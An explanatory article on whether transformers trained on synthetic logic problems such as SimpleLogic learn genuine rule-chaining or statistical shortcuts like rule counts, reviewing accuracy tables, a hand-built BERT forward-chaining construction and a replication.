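# Statistical shortcuts that imitate rule-chaining in trained language models

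## What is rule-chaining, and what counts as a shortcut?

Rule-chaining means deriving a conclusion by applying if-then rules in sequence, where each rule uses what earlier ones established. Suppose Bob is big, big people are rough, and rough people are green. The first step concludes that Bob is rough, and the second uses that result to conclude that he is green. Logic programs do this by an explicit procedure. Language models, which are neural networks that learn from text, have no such procedure built in, but researchers can train them on many thousands of small logic problems until they answer almost every new one correctly.

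A model with high accuracy may be applying the rules one after another, or it may have learned a shortcut, a different procedure that gives the same answers on the problems it is given. Researchers have tried to find out which it is, partly by changing the test problems and partly by examining activity inside the network.

### Facts, rules and queries

Each problem in this research gives some premises and then a query, a statement that may or may not follow from them. A premise is either a fact or a rule. Facts, and the conditions and conclusions of rules, are atoms. An atom is a single statement, such as "Alice is happy", whose inner structure doesn't affect the logic, so a letter can stand for it. Most of the experiments allow only definite clauses, rules of the form "if A and B, then C" with one conclusion and no negation. A fact is a definite clause with no conditions.

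The restriction to definite clauses keeps the logic easy. Reasoning in full propositional logic is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly, but a conventional program can work through definite clauses in time proportional to the length of the problem. For such problems, *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines a query as provable if the text states it as a fact, or if some rule concludes it and all the conditions of that rule are provable.

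Take five premises:

- A
- B
- if A then C
- if B and C then D
- if B and G then E

Forward chaining starts from the facts. In each round it applies every rule whose conditions are all on the list of proved atoms, and it stops when a round adds nothing. Here the list begins with A and B. In round one, "if A then C" applies and adds C. The rule for D does not apply yet, because C was not on the list when the round began. In round two, B and C are both on the list, so the rule for D applies and adds D. The only unused rule is then "if B and G then E". G is not on the list, so the procedure stops with A, B, C and D.

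Backward chaining starts from the query and looks for rules and facts that would prove it. For D it finds one rule, which replaces the question about D with questions about B and C. B is a fact. C is the conclusion of "if A then C", and A is a fact too. The successful search leaves behind a proof tree, with the query at the root, the rules as branchings and the facts as leaves:

```
D            by "if B and C then D"
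├── B        fact
└── C        by "if A then C"
    └── A    fact
```

The premise "if B and G then E" is not part of this tree. D can be proved without it, but removing any of the other four premises would leave D without a proof.

The query E fails because its only rule requires B and G, and G is neither a fact nor the conclusion of any rule. The datasets label such a query "false" under the closed-world assumption, which treats anything without a proof as false. Reiter (1977) described this assumption for question-answering systems in *On Closed World Data Bases*. Without this convention, the answer would be "unknown", because definite clauses by themselves never entail a negation, as the textbook section *5.7 Complete Knowledge Assumption* on artint.info explains. Establishing "true" takes only one proof, but establishing "false" requires ruling out every possible route to the query.

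Reasoning depth measures how long the chain is. For a true query, it is the depth of the shallowest proof tree, so A has depth 0, C has depth 1 and D has depth 2. For a false query, the usual definition finds the depth of the shallowest failing branch in each possible proof tree and takes the maximum. E has only one possible tree, which fails at G, one rule below the root, so its depth is 1. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, point out that this definition suits only backward chaining. A forward chainer cannot answer "false" until nothing new follows, which takes two rounds here, so by their measure E has depth 2. Experimenters use depth to balance true and false queries, and a dataset that looks balanced by one measure can be unbalanced by the other.

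### One pass through a transformer

The models are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these lists. Each layer has an attention part, which gives each token a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's numbers separately. The model computes its answer from one token's numbers after the last layer.

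To chain rules, attention could check whether a rule's conditions hold elsewhere in the text, and the feed-forward part could then mark the conclusion as proved. If one layer can perform one such check, as Vompa and Tammet assume in their analysis, then each layer performs at most one round of forward chaining, so C becomes available after one layer and D after two.

All tokens in a layer are updated at the same time, so a single pass has only as many sequential steps as the model has layers. That number is fixed in advance, however long the chain of rules is. A model that writes out its reasoning can take more steps, because it can write down an intermediate conclusion, read it back and continue from there. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that such written steps add serial computation. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal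 (2022) proved, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that a model that must answer at once cannot solve problems with Horn clauses, which include definite clauses, exactly once the input is large enough. The problems in these experiments are small, so this proof does not rule out that a model with enough layers could chain the rules properly, but the model could also use a shortcut.

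### Statistical and computational shortcuts

A statistical shortcut relies on some property of the problem that correlates with the answer. The simplest example is the number of rules. Extra rules can only add conclusions, so in a large random sample, problems with many rules tend to have provable queries, and a model can do better than chance by answering "true" when there are many rules. If we replace "if A then C" with "if G then C" in the five premises above, the number of facts, the number of rules and the length of every rule stay the same, but C and D no longer follow. A procedure that depends only on those counts would give the same answer in both cases, so it would get one of them wrong.

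A computational shortcut gets the result of many sequential steps in far fewer layers, and it may be exactly correct. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, illustrate it with parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The step-by-step method keeps one bit and flips it at every 1, which takes as many steps as the string has symbols. A transformer can instead add up all the 1s in a single attention layer and use the feed-forward part to determine whether the total is odd, without ever keeping a running bit.

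Rules can be merged in a similar way. "If A then C" and "if B and C then D" combine into "if A and B then D", which proves D directly from the facts. In an example by Vompa and Tammet, two rounds of merging reduce a chain of four one-condition rules to a single rule. The logic is sound and the answer is right, but C is never proved as a separate atom. This doesn't matter to someone who wants only the answer, but someone trying to read the model's intermediate conclusions from its internal activity may not find C.

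The two kinds can overlap. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on parity with strings in which half the symbols were ones on average, and accuracy fell as they moved that share away from half. They attribute this to the models having learned to count, but having learned which totals are odd only for totals common in training. Counting is a valid method for parity, but a model that has learned it incompletely still depends on the statistics of its training data.

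### What a test can reveal

The standard account of shortcut learning is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions no longer matched, because it had learned to classify by location instead of shape.

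An in-distribution test uses new examples from the same source as the training data, while an out-of-distribution test uses examples from a systematically different source. In the training pictures, shape, location and the number of white pixels each separated the stars from the moons, so no in-distribution test, however large, could have shown which of them the network used. Geirhos and colleagues therefore define a shortcut as a decision rule that succeeds in-distribution and fails out-of-distribution. This definition covers statistical shortcuts but excludes computational shortcuts that are exactly correct.

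Logic problems suit this method unusually well. The correct answer depends only on the premises, so if a model chains rules, its accuracy should not depend on how the problems were generated. However, a model with too few layers will fail on deep problems even if it chains correctly on shallow ones. A failure on longer chains could therefore reflect either a shortcut or a lack of layers, an ambiguity that doesn't arise at familiar depths. The method also can't detect an exact computational shortcut, which always gives correct answers. Detecting one requires examining the model's internal computation.

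### The "soft reasoners" of 2020

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) put the question in its present form in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*. Their program randomly generated small theories of at most 16 facts and 9 rules, about people who are "young" or "rough" or animals that chase one another. Half of the theories included negation, so the language was somewhat richer than definite clauses. A formal reasoner applied forward chaining to each theory until nothing new followed, then supplied the correct labels under the closed-world assumption. Templates turned the theories and questions into English. They built five datasets of 100,000 questions each, with maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, and on each they trained RoBERTa, a transformer pretrained on ordinary text, to output true or false.

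Every model scored above 99% on unseen questions from its own dataset. Clark and colleagues also tested the models on chains longer than any in their training data. The table shows percent accuracy by test question depth.

| Greatest depth in training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 57.9 | 34.3 | 20.4 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 100 | 99.0 | 36.8 | 23.1 | 11.4 | 12.3 |
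| 2 | 100 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 71.1 | 43.4 | 37.2 |
| 3 | 100 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 97.6 |
| 5 | 100 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.8 |

The fourth row shows that a model trained on chains of up to three steps did almost as well on chains of five. Clark and colleagues concluded that transformers can emulate the input-output behaviour of a formal reasoner, but they explicitly left open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'".

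The top row shows that a perfect score can mean little. The model trained only on depth-0 data had learned to answer "false" to anything the text did not state outright. This procedure is always right on that model's own dataset, but it scores below 50% from depth 2 onward, where most of the questions had provable answers. A 50% baseline is also wrong for deep questions, because reversing every answer this model gave at depth 5 would have produced a score of 88.8%. The 97.6% in the fourth row is still well above that, but the margin is smaller than a comparison with 50% suggests.

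Other results in the same study are hard to reconcile with rule-chaining. Clark and colleagues took 5,904 provable queries from the theories without negation and deleted the premises one at a time. Deleting a critical premise, meaning one that every proof uses, should change the answer from true to false. Among the cases that the model had originally answered correctly, its answer changed 81% of the time. In the other 3,895 cases it still answered "true", although no alternative proof remained. Accuracy over all the altered problems was nevertheless 96.3%, because most deletions removed a premise that did not affect the answer.

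Clark and colleagues also tested the models on hand-written rule sets. Most scores were above 90%. On the largest set, which described an electrical circuit, the model trained to the greatest depth scored only 76.7%, while the model trained up to depth 1 scored 97.5%. They traced the errors to a type of unprovable query that their generator had hardly ever produced. A procedure that applies the rules would answer such a query correctly, however rare it was in training.

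To check that the data were not trivially easy, the team ran a simpler neural network, which scored between 58% and 72% on its own test questions. This rules out cues that a weak model can exploit, but a large transformer may find subtler ones. The test on longer chains would not expose them, because the same generator produced both the short and the long chains.

In *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, Richardson and Sabharwal (2021) raised the related objection that randomly sampled theories are not necessarily hard. They found that the 2020 dataset contained only the easiest types of deductive problem, and that models trained on such data were not robust when the sampling favoured harder problems. In their view, claiming that a model has learned an algorithm requires evidence from the hardest cases.

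Zhang and colleagues tested models on SimpleLogic, a family of templated English problems built from definite clauses. They changed how the problems were sampled but kept the logic, vocabulary and range of depths the same. Models with near-perfect accuracy under one sampling method made large errors under another.

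## What do models trained on SimpleLogic learn?

SimpleLogic is deliberately plain. Its problems need no background knowledge and all follow the same sentence patterns, so a model cannot fail on them because of unusual wording. Zhang and colleagues set these limits:

- A problem has between 5 and 30 atoms, all from a fixed list of 150 adjectives such as "happy" and "complicated".
- The number of facts lies between one and the number of atoms.
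- There are at most four rules per atom, so a problem with 30 atoms has no more than 120 rules.
- Every rule has one to three conditions.
- The reasoning depth lies between 0 and 6.

Templates turn each problem into statements about someone called Alice. In one published example, Alice is shiny, tender and lonely, and the query is whether she is dull. The text contains dozens of rules, but three are enough to answer the query: if lonely, then tame; if tame, then friendly; if friendly, then dull. The answer is true, and the reasoning depth is 3.

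Another example has ten atoms, 36 rules and one fact, that Alice is frail. The query is whether she is disgusted. Forward chaining proves that she is helpless, broad-minded, impatient and long, and then it stops. The other five atoms are "disgusted", "gifted", "fancy", "blushing" and "frantic", and every rule that concludes one of them requires another of them. None of the five can be proved, so the answer is false. Three rules conclude "disgusted", so someone who only noticed how many rules lead towards it could easily guess wrong.

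The adjectives have no meaning within a problem, so "frail" implies "helpless" only if a rule connects them. But a pretrained model was trained on ordinary text that contains these words. *Reasoning in Transformers* (Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson, 2024) describes a related model that occasionally treated "adorable" as "cute", in fewer than one in ten thousand problems. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) adds a version of the benchmark that avoids this issue by replacing words with random strings of characters.

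Memorisation cannot explain success on these problems. Van den Broeck (2023), in *AI can learn from data. But can it learn to reason?*, puts the number of possible problems at about 10^360, so any training set covers only a tiny fraction of them.

### How BERT could chain rules

A model can't learn a procedure that its architecture can't carry out, so Zhang and colleagues first checked that BERT, the predecessor of RoBERTa, can perform forward chaining. They used a version with 12 layers that represents each token by 768 numbers, and set its parameters by hand so that each middle layer performs one round of forward chaining.

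The first layer rewrites the text in a uniform format. Each atom has a signature, a list of about 60 numbers that serves as its name. The network compares two signatures by computing their dot product, multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. A signature's dot product with itself is 1, while any two different signatures have a dot product below 0.5. Zhang and colleagues found suitable signatures by drawing random lists, which took no more than 200 attempts. Next to each signature is a truth value, which is 1 if the network has proved the atom and 0 otherwise.

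A rule then becomes one long list with four slots, three for conditions and one for the conclusion. If a rule has fewer than three conditions, a dummy atom that is always true fills the empty slots. A fact P becomes the rule "if true, then P", and the query Q becomes "if Q, then Q". Every atom P that appears as a condition also gets a dummy rule, "if false, then P", which can never prove anything but ensures that P is the conclusion of at least one rule.

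In each of the following layers, attention carries truth values from conclusions to conditions. Three attention heads, which are separate attention calculations within one layer, handle the three condition slots. Each head compares the atom in its slot with the conclusion of every rule in the problem and computes a score. A matching signature contributes β, where β is a large constant, a different signature contributes less than β/2, and a truth value of 1 adds another β/4. That gives the following scores:

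| Conclusion of the other rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Same atom, proved | 5β/4 |
| Same atom, not proved | β |
| Different atom | less than 3β/4 |

Attention converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If β is above 300 ln 10, or about 691, nearly all of the weight goes to the conclusions with the highest score. A condition therefore receives a value between 0.8 and 1.0 if some rule has already proved its atom, and a value between 0 and 0.2 if none has. Without the dummy rules, an atom that no rule concludes would have no match, and its value would come from unrelated atoms, some of which might be proved.

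The feed-forward part then checks each rule separately. It adds the values of the three conditions to get a sum s, and it sets the truth value of the conclusion to

```
10 [ReLU(s − 2.3) − ReLU(s − 2.4)]
```

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0. The rule "if B and C then D" from the earlier example has the dummy atom in its third slot. At a layer where B is proved and C is not, attention might supply 0.9 for B, 0.1 for C and 0.9 for the dummy atom, so s is 1.9. Both ReLU terms are then 0, and D stays unproved. One layer later C is proved too, and the three values might all be 0.9, so s is 2.7. The two terms are then 0.4 and 0.3, and ten times their difference is 1, so the network marks D as proved.

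The formula gives the right result for every value that attention can supply. If one condition is unproved, s is at most 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.2 = 2.2, and the result is 0. If all three are proved, s is at least 2.4. For any s that large, the two terms differ by exactly 0.1, so the result is 1. Each layer rounds its truth values back to exactly 0 or 1, so small inaccuracies in attention do not build up over a long chain.

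The last layer reads off the truth value of the query. Because another layer prepares the text, a model with n layers can handle n − 2 steps of reasoning, or ten for this version of BERT. Zhang and colleagues also programmed the hand-built network, and it solved problems up to depth 10 with 100% accuracy using only a small share of BERT's parameters. SimpleLogic problems stop at depth 6, so a trained BERT that fails on them has enough layers to solve them.

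The proof only shows what BERT can represent. Training starts from other parameter values and gradually adjusts them to fit examples, and the proof doesn't imply that this process leads to forward chaining.

### Three ways to sample problems

Choosing SimpleLogic training examples by giving every possible problem the same chance is useless in practice, because the model would almost never see a small problem. Each additional rule multiplies the number of possible problems many times over, so the largest problems vastly outnumber all the others. Zhang and colleagues calculated that over 99.99% of such a sample would have exactly 30 atoms and 120 rules.

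They wrote two samplers that cover the different sizes more evenly. Rule-Priority (RP) draws the rules first and works out the answer afterwards:

1. Choose the number of atoms, then the number of facts and the number of rules, with every permitted value equally likely.
2. Draw that many adjectives from the list.
3. For each rule, draw one to three atoms as conditions and a different atom as the conclusion.
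4. Draw the facts and the query at random.
5. Run forward chaining to find the label.

Label-Priority (LP) fixes the answers first and then draws rules that fit them:

1. Choose the number of atoms and the number of rules, and arrange the atoms in layers.
2. Label each atom true or false at random.
3. For each atom above the bottom layer, add a rule that concludes it from one to three atoms in the layer below with the same label.
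4. Add random distractor rules until the number of rules is right, but leave out any rule that would derive a false atom from true ones.
5. Use the true atoms of the bottom layer as the facts, draw a query and look up its label.

Step 3 gives each true atom a proof, and the restriction in step 4 ensures that false atoms have none, so LP never has to compute a label.

Both samplers can produce the same problem. Suppose the facts are B and C, and the rules are "if A and B then D", "if B then E" and "if B and C then F". RP could draw these premises and then compute that B, C, E and F are true while A and D are false. LP could start from those six labels, choose B and C as the facts and draw the same three rules. According to Zhang and colleagues, each sampler can produce every problem in SimpleLogic, so the two differ only in how often they produce each one.

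Typical RP and LP problems nevertheless look different. Vompa and Tammet describe RP problems as entangled, while LP problems have a hierarchical backbone hidden among distractors. The backbone creates regularities. For example, a false atom above the bottom layer of an LP problem normally has at least one rule whose conditions are all false. In an RP problem, a false atom may have no rules at all, or only rules in which a single condition fails. A model trained on LP could come to depend on such a regularity without losing accuracy on LP.

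Both datasets contain equal numbers of problems at each depth from 0 to 6. The 2022 preprint gives 80,000 per depth, or 560,000 for each sampler, whereas the 2023 published version gives 40,000 per depth, or 280,000 for each sampler. The two versions report the same accuracy figures for the main experiments, so it is unclear which dataset size produced them.

The datasets have equal numbers of queries at each depth, but not equal numbers of true and false answers. The error tables of Enström and colleagues imply that about 80% of the depth-0 queries in the RP test set are true, but only 24% of those at depth 6. The datasets also measure the depth of false queries by backward chaining, so most false queries in RP are shallow when measured by forward chaining, as Vompa and Tammet found. A problem in which forward chaining runs for many rounds is therefore more likely to have a true query, and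 a model could exploit that.

The third sampler, LP\*, is a modified LP that produces more alternative proof trees on average. Vompa and Tammet describe the change as an increase in cyclic dependencies, where atoms appear in one another's proofs. Zhang and colleagues used LP\* only for testing.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar problems

Zhang and colleagues trained one BERT on RP and another on LP, then tested each on held-out problems from both samplers. They also trained a model on a mixture of RP and LP. The table gives percent accuracy by reasoning depth. Each column heading names the training data first and the test data second.

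| Depth | RP to RP | RP to LP | LP to LP | LP to RP | Both to both | Both to LP\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 66.9 | 99.9 | 97.2 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 53.0 | 99.8 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 54.2 | 99.4 | 80.3 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 59.5 | 98.8 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 | 98.1 | 55.6 |
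| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 99.0 | 69.2 | 95.6 | 55.2 |

Every model did very well on the kind of problem it had seen in training. The RP-trained model answered 95.5% of depth-6 problems correctly on RP, but only 57.3% on LP. The LP-trained model was almost perfect on LP but fell to 53.0% on RP problems that need just two steps.

The mixed model learned to handle both RP and LP. But its accuracy fell to 80.3% at depth 3 and 55.2% at depth 6 on LP\*, which Zhang and colleagues made by slightly changing the LP sampler. They found no sign that adding more kinds of problems to the training data would eventually produce a model that reasons correctly.

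Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with T5, a pretrained transformer that generates text. Like BERT, T5 reached near-perfect accuracy on its training distribution but, in their words, "fails catastrophically" on the others.

Van den Broeck argued in his talk that a larger model would not do better, because these models are already about 99% accurate on their training distribution. With so few errors, training has little left to correct, whatever the model's size. This is a good reason not to expect size alone to solve the problem, but it isn't conclusive, since two models can fit the same examples equally well and still behave differently on new ones. Vompa and Tammet trained eight-layer models on RP and raised their accuracy on LP by changing the training data and objective, so Zhang and colleagues' claim that a model fails "almost inevitably" on another distribution is too strong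 as a general rule.

Some later summaries also overstate the original result. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Statistical Learning* that performance drops to chance on an alternative distribution. This is roughly true of the RP-trained model on LP problems of depth 6, but the model still answers more than 99% of LP problems correctly at depth 2.

### The replication

Enström and colleagues retrained BERT on the same benchmark with the same settings and random seeds. They found the same overall pattern, but some of the numbers differ considerably. The last column below, calculated from their error tables, shows the accuracy of always giving the more common answer at each depth of the RP test set.

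| Depth | RP to LP, original | RP to LP, replication | LP to RP, original | LP to RP, replication | More common answer, RP test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 80 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 66.9 | 92.5 | 75 |
| 2 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 53.0 | 64.5 | 65 |
| 3 | 96.0 | 94.3 | 54.2 | 60.2 | 54 |
| 4 | 90.4 | 83.8 | 59.5 | 67.6 | 60 |
| 5 | 75.0 | 65.6 | 65.6 | 72.6 | 70 |
| 6 | 57.3 | 50.0 | 69.2 | 69.9 | 76 |

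The RP-trained model behaved much as before, except that its accuracy on LP fell somewhat faster with depth. The largest difference was in the LP-trained model's accuracy on one-step RP problems, which was 92.5% in the replication and 66.9% in the original. Enström and colleagues attribute such differences to factors like hardware, which can change training even when the seeds are the same. The amount of data may also have contributed, because they trained on the smaller datasets of 280,000 problems and the original figures may come from the larger ones.

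The original and replicated models scored almost the same on one-step LP problems (100.0% and 99.8%) but 25.6 points apart on one-step RP problems. Whatever the cause, the usual test did not reveal this gap. The accuracy of a single trained model on an unfamiliar distribution is therefore a rough indication at best, and conclusions should rest on patterns that both runs share.

In the original results, the LP-trained model's accuracy on RP is oddly higher for longer chains, rising from 53.0% at depth 2 to 69.2% at depth 6. The share of false queries in RP (last column) also rises over this range, from 35% to 76%, so a model that mostly answers "false" to deep queries would improve without doing any more reasoning. Enström and colleagues found that another LP-trained model answered "false" too often as depth increased. At depth 6, both LP-trained BERTs scored below the 76% they would have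 reached by always answering "false".

At depth 1, the original model's accuracy of 66.9% is below the 75% that always answering "true" would score, assuming its test set had the same mix of answers. The replicated model scored well above 75% at depth 1, but its 64.5% at depth 2 was no better than always answering "true".

### What the failure proves

Van den Broeck calls the results a paradox because a model that had learned to reason should not fail on another sample of the same problems, yet its near-perfect accuracy on the first sample is baffling if it had not. Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT has not learned to reason, since forward chaining would have worked equally well on RP and LP.

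This is a sound argument against the claim that BERT learned the complete procedure. The hand-built network shows that BERT has enough layers to carry out the procedure, and the training data included depth 6, so the models were not tested on longer chains than they had seen in training.

György and colleagues propose a still stricter standard, exact learning, following a 1988 definition by Dana Angluin. It requires a low error on the worst input, whereas ordinary machine learning minimises the average error over some distribution of problems. They point out that this is equivalent to doing well on every possible distribution, because a distribution could consist only of the inputs a model gets wrong. The RP-trained model fails this standard even on RP, where 4.5% of its answers at depth 6 are wrong.

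A model that lacks the complete procedure might use no rule-chaining at all, or it might chain rules correctly for a few steps and guess when a query needs more. Either model would fail at depth 6 on an unfamiliar distribution, so this failure alone doesn't show what a model learned.

The RP-trained model's results fit partial chaining quite well. In both runs it scored at least 99% on LP at depths 0, 1 and 2, and its accuracy then fell steadily as the chains grew longer. A count of rules or facts seems unlikely to give such accurate answers on problems from a different sampler. Zhang and colleagues noted the good results below depth 3 but stressed that accuracy stayed below 100% even on familiar problems, as they would expect of a model that uses statistical features. However, accuracy scores alone cannot confirm partial chaining, and some of the results count against its simplest forms.

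If true and false answers were about equally common at depth 4, a model that chained three steps and then guessed at random would get about half of those problems right. The RP-trained models scored 90.4% and 83.8% on LP at that depth. Either their chaining becomes gradually less reliable, or they guess considerably better than chance.

The results on LP\* are harder to reconcile with partial chaining. Cycles don't stop forward chaining from working, and additional proofs only give it more ways to reach the query. A model that chained reliably for two or three steps should therefore have done as well on LP\* as on LP at those depths. But the mixed model, trained on both RP and LP, scored 92.5% on LP\* at depth 2 and 80.3% at depth 3. If it does chain rules, its accuracy must depend on how the rules are arranged as well as on the number of steps.

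The original and replicated LP-trained models gave different results on RP problems. The original could not reliably apply a single rule, so it is unlikely to have learned any chaining that carries over from LP. The replicated model usually could apply one rule, but on problems that required two steps it did no better than always giving the most common answer.

Whether a model's errors fall on true or false queries would be more informative than how many errors it makes. The hand-built network never marks an atom as proved unless a proof exists, so with too few layers it would still answer every false query correctly and would fail only on true queries whose proofs are too deep. A model that stops chaining early and answers "false" by default would show the same pattern. A model that guesses from statistical features would make mistakes on both true and false queries, and those mistakes would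 correlate with the features.

Partial chaining also cannot explain the RP-trained model's success on RP itself. At depth 6, the model answered 95.5% of RP problems correctly, compared with 57.3% of LP problems. If it can chain only a few steps, it must use some other property of RP problems to answer most of the deep queries correctly, and the number of rules could be one such property.

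## Why do counts of rules and facts predict the answer?

Zhang and colleagues define a statistical feature as any property of a problem that correlates with its answer. The number of rules is a strong one. In RP, the answer is true for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. A program that only counted the rules could answer "true" to every 80-rule problem and be right more than 90% of the time.

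### More premises can only add conclusions

The main reason is that definite clauses are monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never makes a provable atom unprovable. A proof stays valid whatever else the text contains, but an extra premise can supply the missing piece of a proof. Take the earlier premises A, B, "if A then C", "if B and C then D" and "if B and G then E". The query E has no proof, but adding either the fact G or the rule "if D then E" would give it one. No added premise could invalidate the proof of D. This holds only because the rules contain no negation. If a rule could have the condition "not G", adding the fact G might remove a conclusion.

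Suppose a sampler fixes the atoms, the facts and the query, then draws rules one at a time. Each new rule either leaves the answer unchanged or turns it from false to true, so the share of true answers across many such problems cannot fall as the number of rules grows.

The chance that the query is provable can rise quickly with the number of rules. As a rough calculation, suppose there are ten atoms, of which three are facts and a fourth is the query, and every rule has one condition. A random rule concludes the query with probability 1/10, and its condition is one of the three facts with probability 3/9, so it proves the query directly with probability 1/30. Among r independent rules, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (29/30)^r, which is 29% for 10 rules and 74% for 40. Longer chains raise both figures.

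Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of rules should be a statistical feature of any dataset not deliberately designed to prevent it. They confirmed the trend in RP, LP and uniform samples, although its shape differs among the three. Their conclusion is a little too broad, because they assume that a sampler draws rules without regard to the answer. LP labels the atoms before it draws rules, so the label of a randomly chosen query should be almost independent of the number of rules. The trend in LP probably arises later, when the experimenters select equal numbers of problems at each depth.

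The LP data of Vompa and Tammet, who measure depth by forward chaining, illustrate how this could happen. A true query of depth 3 can come from a problem where forward chaining continues for many more rounds, but a false query has depth 3 only if forward chaining stops after exactly three. At equal depth, true queries therefore tend to come from problems with longer chains, which generally have more atoms and rules. The number of different atoms in the rules correlates with the answer in these data, which is consistent with this explanation.

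### Facts, rule lengths and the query itself

The monotonicity argument applies to facts as well as rules. Rule length also matters. In the ten-atom example, a rule with three conditions proves the query directly with probability 1/840, because its conditions must be exactly the three facts. A rule with one condition is 28 times as likely to do so.

Zhang and colleagues capture this with the branching factor, the average number of atoms per premise:

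```
branching factor = (number of facts + total length of the rules)
                   / (number of facts + number of rules)
```

A rule's length is the number of its conditions plus one for its conclusion, and a fact has length 1. The branching factor is the average length of the facts and rules. The five premises above contain two facts and three rules of lengths 2, 3 and 3, so their branching factor is (2 + 8) / (2 + 3) = 2.0. In RP, the share of true answers falls as the branching factor rises.

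However, making a query provable can either lower or raise the branching factor. Adding the fact G to the five premises makes E provable and lowers the branching factor to 1.83. Adding the rule "if A and B then E" instead also makes E provable but raises the branching factor to 2.17. The branching factor's relationship to the answer therefore depends on the mix of problems in the dataset.

Vompa and Tammet measured such correlations in their own RP and LP datasets, which contain equal numbers of true and false queries at each depth. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect linear relationship with the answer, and 0 means no linear relationship. A positive value means the answer is more often true when the feature is large.

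| Feature | RP | LP |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Number of facts | 0.12 | −0.17 |
| Rules per fact | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Branching factor | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Average conditions per rule | 0.04 | −0.09 |
| Rules that conclude the query | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Rules that have the query as a condition | 0.26 | −0.17 |

Four of the seven correlations have opposite signs in RP and LP. For example, a model that learned from RP to lean towards "true" when there are many facts would lean the wrong way on LP. The negative correlation between the number of facts and "true" answers in LP fits how LP arranges atoms. Its facts come from the bottom layer, and a problem with more layers has fewer atoms in each. If true queries tend to come from problems with long chains, they also tend to come from problems with few facts.

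The small positive correlation for the branching factor in RP contradicts the downward trend that Zhang and colleagues found. The two teams balanced their datasets differently and may also have calculated the branching factor differently. Either way, the direction of the correlation does not hold for all logic problems.

The best single predictor in RP is the number of rules that conclude the query. It is also the hardest to dismiss as a mere statistic, because a query that is neither a fact nor the conclusion of any rule must be false, and checking for this is the first step of backward chaining. A model reasons correctly when it answers "false" to such a query, but it is guessing when it treats five rules that conclude the query as evidence for "true", even though it may use much the same internal count in both cases.

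### False queries and reasoning depth

Depth is also a statistical feature, because the share of false queries in the RP test set rises steadily from 20% at depth 0 to 76% at depth 6. One likely cause is that deep proofs are rare in random problems. Vompa and Tammet found that the number of provable queries falls exponentially with the length of the shortest proof, even when every problem has 30 atoms, 30 rules and three facts. Mixing small and large problems therefore does not explain the decline. An experimenter who needs as many problems at depth 6 as at depth 1 finds few true queries at depth 6 and fills the rest of the set with false ones.

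The text of a problem does not state its depth, so a model could use this feature only by estimating depth from something else or by working through part of the problem. Enström and colleagues think that one of their models did learn it. They had trained this model on LP to write out a proof before answering, and they tested it on RP. It almost never called a false query true, but it recognised fewer and fewer of the true ones:

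| Depth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True queries answered correctly (%) | 100 | 100 | 74 | 35 | 18 | 7 | 3 |

The model nevertheless scored 76.5% at depth 6, because about 76% of the answers there are false. A learned association between depth and "false" would explain these numbers, but so would partial chaining, in which a model stops after a step or two and answers "false" by default. The table is therefore weaker evidence for a statistical shortcut than Enström and colleagues suggest.

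### Removing the rule count from RP

To find out whether BERT uses the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of RP, called RP_b, in which that number says little about the answer. They set three requirements:

1. For each number of rules, half of the answers are true.
2. Each number of rules is as common as it was in RP.
3. The dataset is as large as RP.

The second requirement rules out simply discarding surplus problems to balance true and false answers. RP contains 6,860 problems with 38 rules and 2,322 with 80 rules. Balancing the answers would leave 6,822 of the 38-rule problems but only 339 of the 80-rule problems, because only about 170 of the 80-rule problems have a false answer. Small problems would then dominate the dataset, and a model would get little practice on large ones.

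Zhang and colleagues instead generated about 5.6 million RP problems, ten times as many as they needed, and selected from those. This took 20 hours on a 40-core processor. They evened out the answers only for problems with up to 80 rules, which make up 90% of RP. In the remaining 10%, the number of rules still predicts the answer.

They then trained one BERT on RP and another on RP_b. Enström and colleagues repeated the experiment. The table gives percent accuracy at depth 6, where the differences are largest.

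| Training data | Test data | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP | RP | 95.5 | 95.9 |
| RP | RP_b | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| RP_b | RP | 97.0 | 96.9 |
| RP_b | RP_b | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| RP | LP | 57.3 | 50.0 |
| RP_b | LP | 68.1 | 57.2 |

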